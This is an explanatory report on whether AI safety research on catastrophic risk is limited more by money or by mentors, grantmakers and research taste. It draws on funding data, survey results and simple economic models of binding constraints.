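# Whether AI safety research on catastrophic risk is limited by funding or by talent and tractability

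## The claim that money is not what limits AI safety research

AI safety research on catastrophic risk is meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a similar scale. Some researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities and deception, study what happens inside them, and look for training methods that give them the aims their developers intended. Others design safeguards that would work even if a model tried to do harm, or work on the rules that governments and companies would need. Many funders and researchers believe that more money would not speed up this work much, because something else limits it more.

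AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI fund their own safety teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, universities, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also do safety research. Researchers from these groups mix a good deal. For example, MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for twelve weeks, recruits its mentors from all three companies, the UK institute and several nonprofits.

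Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research outside AI companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory, is typical. Its *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. AI companies also fund some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations. Governments contribute too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the online grant platform Manifund, lists a US programme that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work.

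### Four versions of the claim

People who say that money is not the problem disagree about what is. Some say it is a shortage of mentors, meaning researchers experienced enough to choose projects and supervise juniors. Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that each senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality drops, "even when funding exists". Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, so money for junior salaries does not lead to research. The interviews gathered impressions, not counts, and MATS has a stake in the conclusion because it trains researchers. MATS calls AI risk the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problem" in a job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026).

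Another version of the claim is that there are too few grantmakers, the people who find, examine and recommend projects to funders. Julian Hazell spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world do this job for AI safety, though he spent only twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. He regularly saw proposals that looked good enough to fund rejected or long delayed, mostly because nobody had time to examine them.

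Another view is that money and willing researchers are available but good research directions are scarce, because few people have research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. In the MATS interviews, taste came out as perhaps the most essential skill in technical work and the hardest to cultivate, which gives this view some support.

The most pessimistic version of this claim is about tractability, or how much progress extra resources would bring. In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which published the piece, reported that some funders doubted safety research could make any progress and were waiting for someone to show that it could.

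These versions of the claim conflict, so four people in the field who say "we are not short of money" may be giving four incompatible diagnoses. Hazell could imagine a world in which money or ideas were the bottleneck, "but we are currently far from that world". Coefficient Giving's September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, similarly reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If Hazell and Coefficient Giving are right, a lack of research directions is not what limits the field. And if the problem is intractable, extra mentors and grantmakers would achieve as little as extra money.

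### From talent gaps to a funding overhang

The claim developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In its early years the movement focused mainly on donations, and its most distinctive career advice was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary. Todd's 2015 article attacked that emphasis. 80,000 Hours defines a cause as having a talent gap if adding a paid worker with a certain skill would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in cash.

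AI safety was one of Todd's examples. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's former name) had added about $1 million, which was all it thought the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Todd knew of other large funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but could not find enough. He thought higher salaries would not help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested.

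80,000 Hours then tried to measure the gap in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), which surveyed 38 people, most of them leaders or staff of effective-altruist organisations, about what held their organisations back. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated their organisations 2.5 for "talent constrained" and 1.2 for "funding constrained". The median respondent thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, and that doubling its pool of applicants would let it do 40% more. Respondents therefore thought money mattered less than applicants, but still mattered.

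80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports scores of 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding in the 2018 round. Both scores rose, and the gap between them stayed the same. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran the survey on a new scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings were 3 for talent and 1 for funding.

All three surveys are weak evidence about AI safety. The 2018 sample of 37 had one person each from DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, alongside people from GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators, which work on global poverty and animal welfare. It also had four from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose staff were unlikely to report a shortage of money. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) lists six from Open Philanthropy and three large donors or advisers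 to organisations in the movement. Gertler conceded in the comments that the event behind the survey "did skew longtermist", meaning towards people who put the far future first. 80,000 Hours thought many answers were gut reactions, and in 2017 a good number of people answered one of the harder questions with the reciprocal of the number they meant.

By late 2018 the phrase "talent gap" was causing trouble, and the organisation that had popularised it said so. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* withdrew the general claim and put a narrower one in its place: fields lack specific skills, and almost never "talent" as such. For AI it named four kinds of people:

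- machine-learning researchers who understood the safety problem, especially those able to do field-defining work;
- operations staff who could run a small nonprofit or an academic institute;
- strategy and policy researchers who could bring order to a field without settled concepts;
- policy experts with the standing to take influential government posts.

The clarification also made the two halves of the original slogan independent claims. An organisation can be short of money, of a skill, of both or of neither, and several in the 2018 survey had reported neither shortage. Some of those might have lacked management capacity or a clear enough idea of what to do next. This account is better than the 2015 one but much harder to test with a rating from 0 to 4.

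In a July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd compared the growth of the effective altruism movement's money and membership. He put committed funds at about $46 billion, up roughly 37% a year since 2015, while the number of active members had recently grown by 10 to 20% a year. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, about 1% of the total. He illustrated the funding "overhang" with deliberately simple numbers. If the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors employed 30% of them at $100,000 each, wages would come to $75 million a year. A 2% return on the capital would be $200 million, leaving $125 million a year with no one to spend it on. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the same calculation leaves $775 million.

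Todd described all his figures as extremely rough, and his $46 billion total became outdated when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, which also ended its grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund. About $39 billion of the total had come from FTX and the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Todd's conclusion about skills has held up better. He expected the worst shortages among people who could think of ways to spend large sums well, run big projects and evaluate grants, and Hazell described similar shortages five years later.

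### The money in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August of that year alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. One grant, to a new alignment research organisation, Resolution, was $160 million, nearly as much as the 2024 total.

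It is far from the only funder. Manifund updated its digest on 1 November 2026, and the larger entries look like this:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money, or what kind of funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Adviser to wealthy donors |
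| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pool of over a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

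Including four smaller funders, the 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, but this total is unreliable. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, for instance, supports BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders. The rows also differ in scope. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, comes from the public grant lists of two Coefficient Giving funds, while Coefficient Giving's own figure, $351 million, covers particular kinds of work. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes the effects of AI on young people, which is not catastrophic-risk research, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the programme's grants. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. In the summer, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had estimated closer to $350 million for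 Longview by doubling half a year's growth in a number on Longview's website.

Although the total is uncertain, spending will have grown severalfold in two years on any reading of the figures. The money comes from a small number of people. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of that total, and Moskovitz also supplies $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders are long-standing. The summer bulletin found little sign of new donors, though Anthropic's planned share sale could bring some in.

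In 2015 Todd pointed to about $11 million from two donors and said that people were scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving now commits close to a hundred times as much in a year and says much the same. The shortage of people may have grown along with the funding. Alternatively, people in a field with a few generous donors may say this at almost any level of spending.

### Rejected applicants and unspent money

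Funders say they cannot spend money fast enough, yet they turn down most applicants and research groups keep asking for donations, which looks contradictory from outside.

A field can be short of a rare skill and still reject most job applicants, so high rejection rates are weak evidence about whether it has enough money. 80,000 Hours pointed out in 2018 that if a typical hiring round accepts 1 to 10% of applicants, an employer three times as keen to hire still accepts only 3 to 30%. MATS admits 4 to 7% of applicants, according to a figure that Hazell quotes from Coefficient Giving's chief executive.

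Rejected projects are harder to reconcile with the claim. In July 2026 a small funding round called grantmaking.ai gave its whole $1 million to 33 of 581 applications. Manifund reports that reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. MATS ended its report on the scarcity of mentors by asking for donations to its next programme. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing that keeps it from doing more. But it says in the same update that it will continue to refuse many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It also says there that it is "hiring aggressively". Five weeks after the update, its careers page listed no open roles, though it still took general expressions of interest.

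In a recruitment appeal titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), who works on AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, wrote that when his team hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could put another $10 million to good use. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary grantmakers, sometimes including him, for a month or two and gives out millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving was begging for grantmakers and the five organisations still had room for more money.

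Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might lack funding. His team may not have had time to look at its latest plans, or it may be in the queue for a renewal. It may want money from donors other than Coefficient Giving, which he said is scarcer. Or it could do something useful with more money, but not useful enough to meet the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which a funder will still make a grant. The first two reasons reflect a shortage of staff on his team. A group that cannot find a second donor is short of money, however much Coefficient Giving has. A group below the bar is turned down by a funder that has the money but expects to find a better use for it.

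## What it means for one input to be the limit

Scott Alexander and Luke Muehlhauser could both be right, because whether the field would gain from one more grantmaker is a separate question from whether METR would gain from another $10 million. Both answers depend on how much of the other inputs is already available.

Economists compare inputs by their marginal value, which here means the extra useful research that one more unit of an input would produce if the other inputs stayed the same. The inputs to safety research include money, mentors, junior researchers, grantmakers, computing power and good questions to work on. The binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise output most for its cost. The definition includes cost because one more mentor will almost always add more than one more dollar. Dividing the marginal value of a mentor by the marginal value of a dollar gives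 the sum of money that would do as much for research as the mentor would. Mentors are the tighter limit if the field can find or train one for less than that sum, and money is the tighter limit if it would have to pay more.

Todd gave a similar definition in a podcast episode, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020), and added that the gaps arise because nobody can perfectly convert one resource into another. 80,000 Hours has sometimes used a looser test, which calls an organisation "talent constrained" if people who could take a job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. The result depends partly on what the candidates could earn elsewhere. The same organisation might count as short of talent if a candidate could otherwise donate $30,000 a year, but short of money if an equally good candidate could donate $1 million.

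Total funding and headcount can't show which input is the limit. Todd's figures in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), the source of the "overhang" arithmetic, come to about $6 million for each active member of the movement. Without the $16.5 billion he attributed to FTX's founders, the same arithmetic still leaves about $370 million a year with no one to spend it on, but that would not have helped a group that had just lost FTX as its funder. His guesses about the value of adding one person or one donor are more useful. He thought one more person well suited to making grants or leading big projects was worth at least as much as a new donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million.

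### A field with 100 mentors

Suppose the field has 100 mentors, who each earn $300,000 a year and can supervise five junior researchers earning $150,000 each. Suppose also that output is the number of supervised juniors, so juniors without a mentor add nothing. The mentors cost $30 million and the 500 juniors cost $75 million, so the field can productively use up to $105 million a year.

An $80 million budget leaves $50 million after the mentors' salaries, enough to hire 333 juniors. Another $1 million would pay for almost seven more. Hiring another mentor instead would reduce the number of juniors by two, because the existing mentors already have 167 empty places and the new salary would come out of the money for juniors.

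With $120 million, all 500 places are full and $15 million is unspent, so another $1 million would not fund anyone else. One more mentor would make room for five more juniors, and the unspent money would cover the $1.05 million that the six of them cost. The field can add 14 mentors this way. It then has $300,000 left, which would pay for a fifteenth mentor but none of that mentor's juniors, so money is the limit again.

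At exactly $105 million, the field lacks both money and mentors, so adding only one of them achieves nothing. There is no mentor to spend extra money on, and funding an extra mentor takes money from juniors who are already at work.

The diagnosis also depends heavily on how many juniors a mentor can supervise. If a mentor can supervise eight, the field can use $150 million, so with $120 million it is short of money. MATS's interviewees agreed that there is a limit, but their impressions do not establish whether it is closer to five or eight.

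### When money can partly replace people

Real organisations have more room to adjust than this. Money can buy computing power, or assistants who take administrative work off a mentor's hands. A common way to allow for this is a formula such as

output = people^0.6 × money^0.4

The exponents are only an illustration. Doubling money alone raises output by 32 per cent, doubling people alone raises it by 52 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. Each extra dollar always raises output, but by less than the one before. After money alone has doubled, an extra dollar adds about a third less than it did, and an extra person adds about a third more.

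The marginal value of a person is 0.6 × output ÷ people, and that of a dollar is 0.4 × output ÷ money. Dividing the first by the second gives the exchange rate, which is 1.5 times the money per person. With 500 people and $100 million, the next person is worth $300,000. If finding and training someone costs $400,000, the field should spend that money on the researchers it already has. If the budget doubles, the next person is worth $600,000, and recruitment becomes the better use of the money. People are then the limit, even though the number of researchers and their ability haven't changed. As recruits arrive, money per person falls, and eventually money is the limit again. Both inputs are scarce throughout, in the sense that more of either would help.

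How easily one input can replace another has a standard measure, the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which an organisation shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. As Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain, a value of 0 means that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the mentor example, and a value of 1 gives a formula like the one above. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily. The general formula is

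output = (0.4 × money^r + 0.6 × people^r)^(1/r)

where r is the elasticity minus one, divided by the elasticity. If each input starts at 1 and the number of people stays fixed, extra money has these effects:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output gain if money doubles | Output gain if money rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% |
| 1 | 32% | 151% |
| 2 | 36% | 248% |

The last three rows differ little for a doubling of funding but widely for a tenfold increase. After a doubling, a funder would struggle to tell from the results of its grants which row applied. At 0.5, no amount of money could raise output by more than 67 per cent. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments were on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, enough for the differences between these rows to matter a great deal.

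The elasticity is hard to measure even with good records. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for computing power and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations. One model gave 2.58, meaning the two replace each other easily. A second model, which allowed for experiments needing more computing power as AI models grow, gave −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions. Since two reasonable models of the same four companies gave such different results, nobody should be confident from intuition alone about how far money can replace mentors.

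### What a recent hire is worth in dollars

Economists who advise governments on growth often use prices to find the binding constraint. The Growth Lab, a research centre at Harvard, expects the constraining input to be scarce and therefore expensive. This method is particularly hard to apply to money. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues, lists the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint among the thorniest findings from more than a decade of practice.

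Salaries in safety research are a poor guide to how much researchers' work is worth. Some economists would say that a lasting shortage only shows that pay is too low. Todd told Koehler that fixed university pay scales and workplace culture hold salaries down, so the best researchers earn far less than the value of their work. 80,000 Hours therefore asked organisations directly to put a price on that work.

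In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of effective-altruist organisations to imagine that a typical recent hire, senior or junior, had to stop working for them or anyone else for three years. It asked how much money the leaders would need today to be indifferent to the loss. The 2017 survey asked a slightly different question, about the person not having been available to hire for a further three years. Between 23 and 27 people answered each version.

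| | Senior, 2017 | Senior, 2018 | Junior, 2017 | Junior, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $500,000 | $380,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Median | $1 million | $3 million | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Average | $8.2 million | $7.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| 90th percentile | $19 million | $20 million | $1 million | $3.21 million |

The senior median tripled between the two years, though 80,000 Hours called the answers very similar. The new wording may explain part of the rise, since losing a trained colleague is worse than recruiting one late. The averages depend on a few huge answers; in 2017, for example, the junior average was higher than the 90th percentile.

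Most of these hires were not safety researchers. Typical senior roles were chief executive and director of operations or research, and typical junior ones included events organiser and web developer. A separate question, closer to AI safety, was how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million.

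Readers asked why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in a forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018). Its main point was that the question about staff value concerned people the organisations had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new hire, by contrast, would take senior staff's time and might not work out. Small organisations can also absorb only a few newcomers a year without damage, so a better candidate for one of those places is very valuable, but many good candidates won't get one. The staff member who wrote the question admitted in the comments that the wording was probably a mistake.

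A deeper problem is that each answer is a ratio between the value of the hire and the value of extra donations. An organisation will name a large sum if the hire is very valuable, but also if extra donations are of little use to it. In the mentor example, a field with $120 million would refuse any sum for one of its mentors, because it cannot spend the money it already has. With $80 million, it would be better off losing the same mentor and saving the salary. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* concedes that the figures might mostly reflect organisations that could raise money whenever they wanted. Respondents could have imagined giving spare money to another group, but 80,000 Hours suspected few did.

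A high ratio suggests that the organisation would rather have the person than the money, but it doesn't show that either would help much. One commenter on the 2018 post pointed out that if organisations have little room for more staff and even less for more money, their preference between the two hardly matters, and donors and applicants should both look elsewhere.

Another commenter, Alex, who had recruited for a different organisation, argued that one more hire might be worth about nothing. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff had given the example of an organisation that spends $1 million a year and creates $10 million of value. A new hire who created another $1 million would add 10 per cent, but managers might have better things to do than recruit, so the organisation could hire slowly even though each hire was valuable. Alex replied that the value of the managers' time must be subtracted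 from the hire's value. If the managers could have created $950,000 by doing something else, the hire adds only $50,000, and an applicant who could donate more than that should keep earning. The staff member objected that if the value of the best alternative is always subtracted, every action except the best one is worth zero or less. Alex's accounting is the right one for finding the binding constraint, because managers' time is also an input, and in this example it is the scarce one.

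Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* split the old question into parts. It surveyed 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism, again not specifically in AI safety. On average, they valued hiring their first choice for a junior post rather than their second at $88,737, and filling the post rather than leaving it empty at $272,222. For a senior post, the figures were $455,278 and $1.45 million. These averages are well below those from 2017 and 2018, as expected if the earlier question included the cost of losing someone already trained. Individual answers still differed by factors of 100 to 1,000, and some respondents found the questions too difficult.

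The same leaders also estimated how much more money their organisations could use in the next year before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time. Their estimates totalled $86 million. They valued good staff highly, but they could also use much more money.

### Averages, single organisations and short horizons

People who discuss staff shortages often confuse the average value of staff with the value of the next hire. 80,000 Hours gives an invented example in which every hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. Candidate A would produce $150,000 of value a year, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After subtracting management time, A adds $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. If an organisation hires A and B, they add an average of $30,000 each, but it should still turn C away. It may badly want another candidate like A, so whether it is short of people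 depends on which people one means.

Open Philanthropy may have been in this position in 2018. More than a hundred applicants for its research jobs had very strong CVs. It gave 12 people trials and hired five. Many readers concluded from the number of strong applicants that it no longer lacked talent, but Todd told Koehler that it still lacked people who could do the job without much training, though he said he did not know Open Philanthropy's reasons.

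One organisation's limit may also differ from the field's. Spartz (2018), in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap*, estimated that AI work was short of about 50 people and had only a small funding gap. A commenter replied that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute worked on AI and was short of money. Both could be true, since another dollar might do a great deal for that institute, but its value to the field depends on what it would achieve elsewhere. Similarly, a transfer between organisations should not be counted as a gain for the field. If a mentor moves from one laboratory to another, the second can take five more juniors, but the first must take five fewer. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately about the value of a person new to the whole community, with the potential of a typical hire. The average answers were $2 million for a junior and $7.3 million for a senior, but they covered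 the person's entire career and cannot be compared with the value of filling one post.

The limiting input can also change over time. 80,000 Hours noted that organisations usually describe what they will lack over about the next year, while someone choosing what to train for needs to look 5 to 20 years ahead. Web developers were in demand in 2016 but near the bottom of the list of needs two years later.

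In the mentor example, suppose one junior in ten becomes a mentor after five years and nobody leaves. A field with $80 million employs 333 juniors and will gain 33 mentors, while a field with $105 million employs 500 and will gain 50. The poorer field is short of money today. If its budget later grows, it will be short of mentors in five years because it couldn't afford to employ more juniors now. In the richer field, mentors are the limit this year, but spending money to train more of them eases that limit later. Koehler suggested that with unlimited time, money could buy almost any mix of people, and Todd agreed that less time means bigger gaps between resources.

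Funding is hard to predict over such periods too. In July 2021 Todd expected the funding overhang to last at least another five years, but warned in the same article that FTX could easily lose 80 per cent of its value. FTX collapsed the following year. Later in 2021, Sempere and Trammell's *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* modelled a movement whose capital earns returns while some of its members leave each year. In their model, if the movement is patient enough, its membership levels off while its spending keeps growing, so earning to give becomes less valuable compared with direct work. Trammell had previously argued that the balance between money and people would fluctuate, but changed his mind because of the model. Michael Dickens objected in the comments that donors also leave and take their capital with them. Trammell replied that this would only lower the rate of return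 in the model, but accepted that it made the movement less likely to be patient enough for the result to hold.

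## Mentors and senior researchers

A field short of mentors can train more, but its existing mentors would have to do the training. A laboratory might have three senior researchers, each supervising as many juniors as they can manage, and enough money for one more salary. A new graduate would need someone to choose a project, check the experiments and read the drafts, which the seniors could do only by neglecting their current juniors. An experienced researcher would need very little of their time, so the laboratory would wait until it could hire one.

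Other laboratories are in the same position and want the same few people. The graduate takes a job in another field and never becomes the senior researcher the laboratory will want in five years. Each employer is acting sensibly, but together they keep supervisors scarce. A laboratory that trained the graduate would bear the whole cost, and a competitor might then hire them away.

The shortage also affects how employers hire. Those who spoke to MATS trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a respected colleague's recommendation, more than credentials, interviews or publications. They felt they couldn't risk a bad hire when supervision was so scarce. Fellowships have become an important route into jobs because they let a mentor watch someone work for a few months. Newcomers therefore need some of a mentor's time to show that they can work with little supervision.

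### What employers told MATS

John Teichman conducted all of MATS's late-2025 interviews and wrote the study, which MATS published in 2026. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming for a mix of funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses and government bodies. Most interviewees led teams or programmes, had founded organisations or did the hiring. Teichman focused on technical research and did fewer interviews about governance. His impressions don't show how many interviewees blamed a lack of supervisors, which could be anywhere from a third to nearly all of them.

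Some larger organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. In governance, the main gap was experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and interviewees thought people learned this mostly by working in government. More mentors at research nonprofits would do little to fill this gap.

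MATS had run a similar study two years earlier, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest. It drew on 31 anonymous interviews and divided researchers into three types. "Connectors" think up new research directions, "Iterators" run experiments quickly within existing ones, and "Amplifiers" manage people and projects. AI companies and small nonprofits most wanted Iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, and the need became strong at about 20. Hardly anyone was looking for Connectors. One interviewee complained that there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good.

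Employers still preferred Iterators in late 2025, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. This forecast deserves some caution because the predictions MATS collected in 2024 were mixed, and MATS told a reader that it had not formally checked how well its 2024 study had held up. That study also described organisations with fewer than ten staff as generally short of money, which the later study does not discuss.

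Both studies draw on MATS's view of who matters in the field, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent surveys. BlueDot Impact has also reported a need for senior researchers, but like MATS, it runs training programmes.

### How fast the number of mentors can grow

Suppose that each mentor trains four juniors in three years, that a quarter of those juniors then become mentors, and that a tenth of the original mentors leave over the same period. A hundred mentors train 400 juniors, who supply 100 new mentors. Ten of the originals leave, so the field ends up with 190. That is growth of about 24 per cent a year, because 1.24 × 1.24 × 1.24 is roughly 1.9. In general,

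yearly growth = (1 + juniors per mentor × share who become mentors − share of mentors who leave)^(1/years) − 1

These figures are only an illustration, but changing them one at a time shows which ones matter:

| Change to the example | Mentors at the end, starting from 100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 after 3 years | 24% |
| No mentors leave | 200 after 3 years | 26% |
| Each mentor trains eight juniors | 290 after 3 years | 43% |
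| Half of juniors become mentors | 290 after 3 years | 43% |
| One junior in eight becomes a mentor | 140 after 3 years | 12% |
| One junior in twenty becomes a mentor | 110 after 3 years | 3% |
| Training takes two years | 190 after 2 years | 38% |
| Training takes five years | 190 after 5 years | 14% |

Keeping every mentor adds only two percentage points. In theory, doubling the number of juniors does as much as doubling the share who become mentors, but a mentor with eight juniors would have less time for each, and fewer of them might learn enough to supervise anyone. The length of training also matters a good deal, but it is hard to shorten because training consists largely of gaining experience.

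The share of juniors who become mentors probably matters most, because it could plausibly be anywhere from one in twenty to one in two. If it fell below one in forty, the number of mentors would shrink. The share also depends on employers, since juniors whom nobody hires rarely become mentors. In the earlier example of a field with 100 mentors, each supervised five juniors, and one junior in ten became a mentor after five years. The number of mentors grew by only 8 per cent a year, even though none left.

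The available statistics don't show what share of trainees later supervise other researchers. MATS reports that 80 per cent of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded an organisation in the field. Both figures are encouraging, but someone can work in AI safety for years without supervising anyone.

Total employment has grown at about the rate in the example, although this is weak evidence about the number of mentors. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 68 active technical organisations with about 620 full-time staff. Its fitted growth rates are 24 per cent a year for organisations and 21 per cent for staff. The same author's estimates of 300 technical staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26 per cent a year. The author found the organisations through web searches and estimated staff numbers from their websites. One commenter,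 who works on technical safety at a university, thought the count missed many people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations.

Recruiting senior people from other fields would be faster than training them. In the example, an outsider who could mentor straight away would add as much as four juniors, and three years sooner. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that funders should approach whole computer-science groups with grants instead of waiting for applications, much as Vannevar Bush recruited American scientists for war research. Its example is Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, two cryptographers whose work researchers already use to design ways of verifying what AI developers are doing. The author found no sign that a safety funder had asked them to do more of it.

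It is uncertain how soon such people could mentor. In 2024 yams and colleagues thought that good experimenters from outside the field could need six months or more to learn it, and that hiring outsiders to set research directions was nearly impossible. But a professor with an established group already knows how to supervise, so they would just need to learn about AI risk, which seems easier than gaining ten years' experience of running research.

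### More fellows than jobs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), by the fieldbuilder Weronika Żurek, reviews about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If the 620 staff counted at technical organisations increased by 21 per cent in a year, that would add about 130 posts. Even if the true number of new posts were three times as high, fellows would far outnumber them.

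The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some people do more than one fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which follows more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, a remote programme that accepts part-timers. Others go to universities or companies that the staff count misses. But if the number of new posts is even roughly right, MATS's 80 per cent can hardly be typical of all fellowships. Żurek also doubted that other programmes placed as many people, especially the short or remote ones.

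Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to research that Żurek had not yet published. Yet many also leave places unfilled, which suggests that mentors are not the only limit. A programme that leaves a place unfilled has decided either that none of the remaining applicants is worth the mentor's time or that it can't tell which of them are.

MATS placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in its summer 2026 round, or little more than one fellow each. Most mentors have other jobs, so this doesn't show how many people they could supervise full-time. But MATS also has more would-be mentors than it uses. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote in a discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that MATS accepted 27 per cent of mentor applicants for winter 2026, down from 100 per cent in summer 2022. In a later version of the post, he wrote that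 mentor applications were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, faster than applications from fellows.

Good mentors are scarce if MATS turned most of these prospective mentors down because they would supervise badly, but more money would have helped if it lacked the staff, stipends or desks to use them. In 2026 MATS moved to three rounds a year to expand, which suggests at least part of the limit was its own capacity.

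Żurek had been in the field for four months and warned that she relied heavily on a few sources, especially MATS and Kidd. She found almost nothing public about hiring at policy organisations, whether incubators lacked good founders, or how many people worked full-time on AI safety in 2026. Without that last number, nobody can estimate with much confidence how many of the year's fellows the field could employ.

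### Rejected applicants and the employers' reply

Many rejected applicants find it hard to believe that the field is short of people. One of them published *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), which records 22 hours spent on a single MATS application, including 13 on forms for particular mentors. The applicant reached a work test but got no offer. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* describes someone who had spent eight years at a leading effective-altruist organisation and was competing with newcomers for their next job.

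In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, from February 2026, a forum user called Nicolae asked 80,000 Hours why organisations didn't create more jobs if they had money and hundreds of excellent applicants. Conor Barnes, who manages the charity's job board, replied that applicants with great credentials often lacked the skills or knowledge of the field that a job required, and that organisations lacked the management to absorb more people. Nicolae answered that technology companies had hired and trained imperfect candidates during the COVID boom because they badly needed staff, and that if management was the obstacle, safety organisations should be spending money on managers and training.

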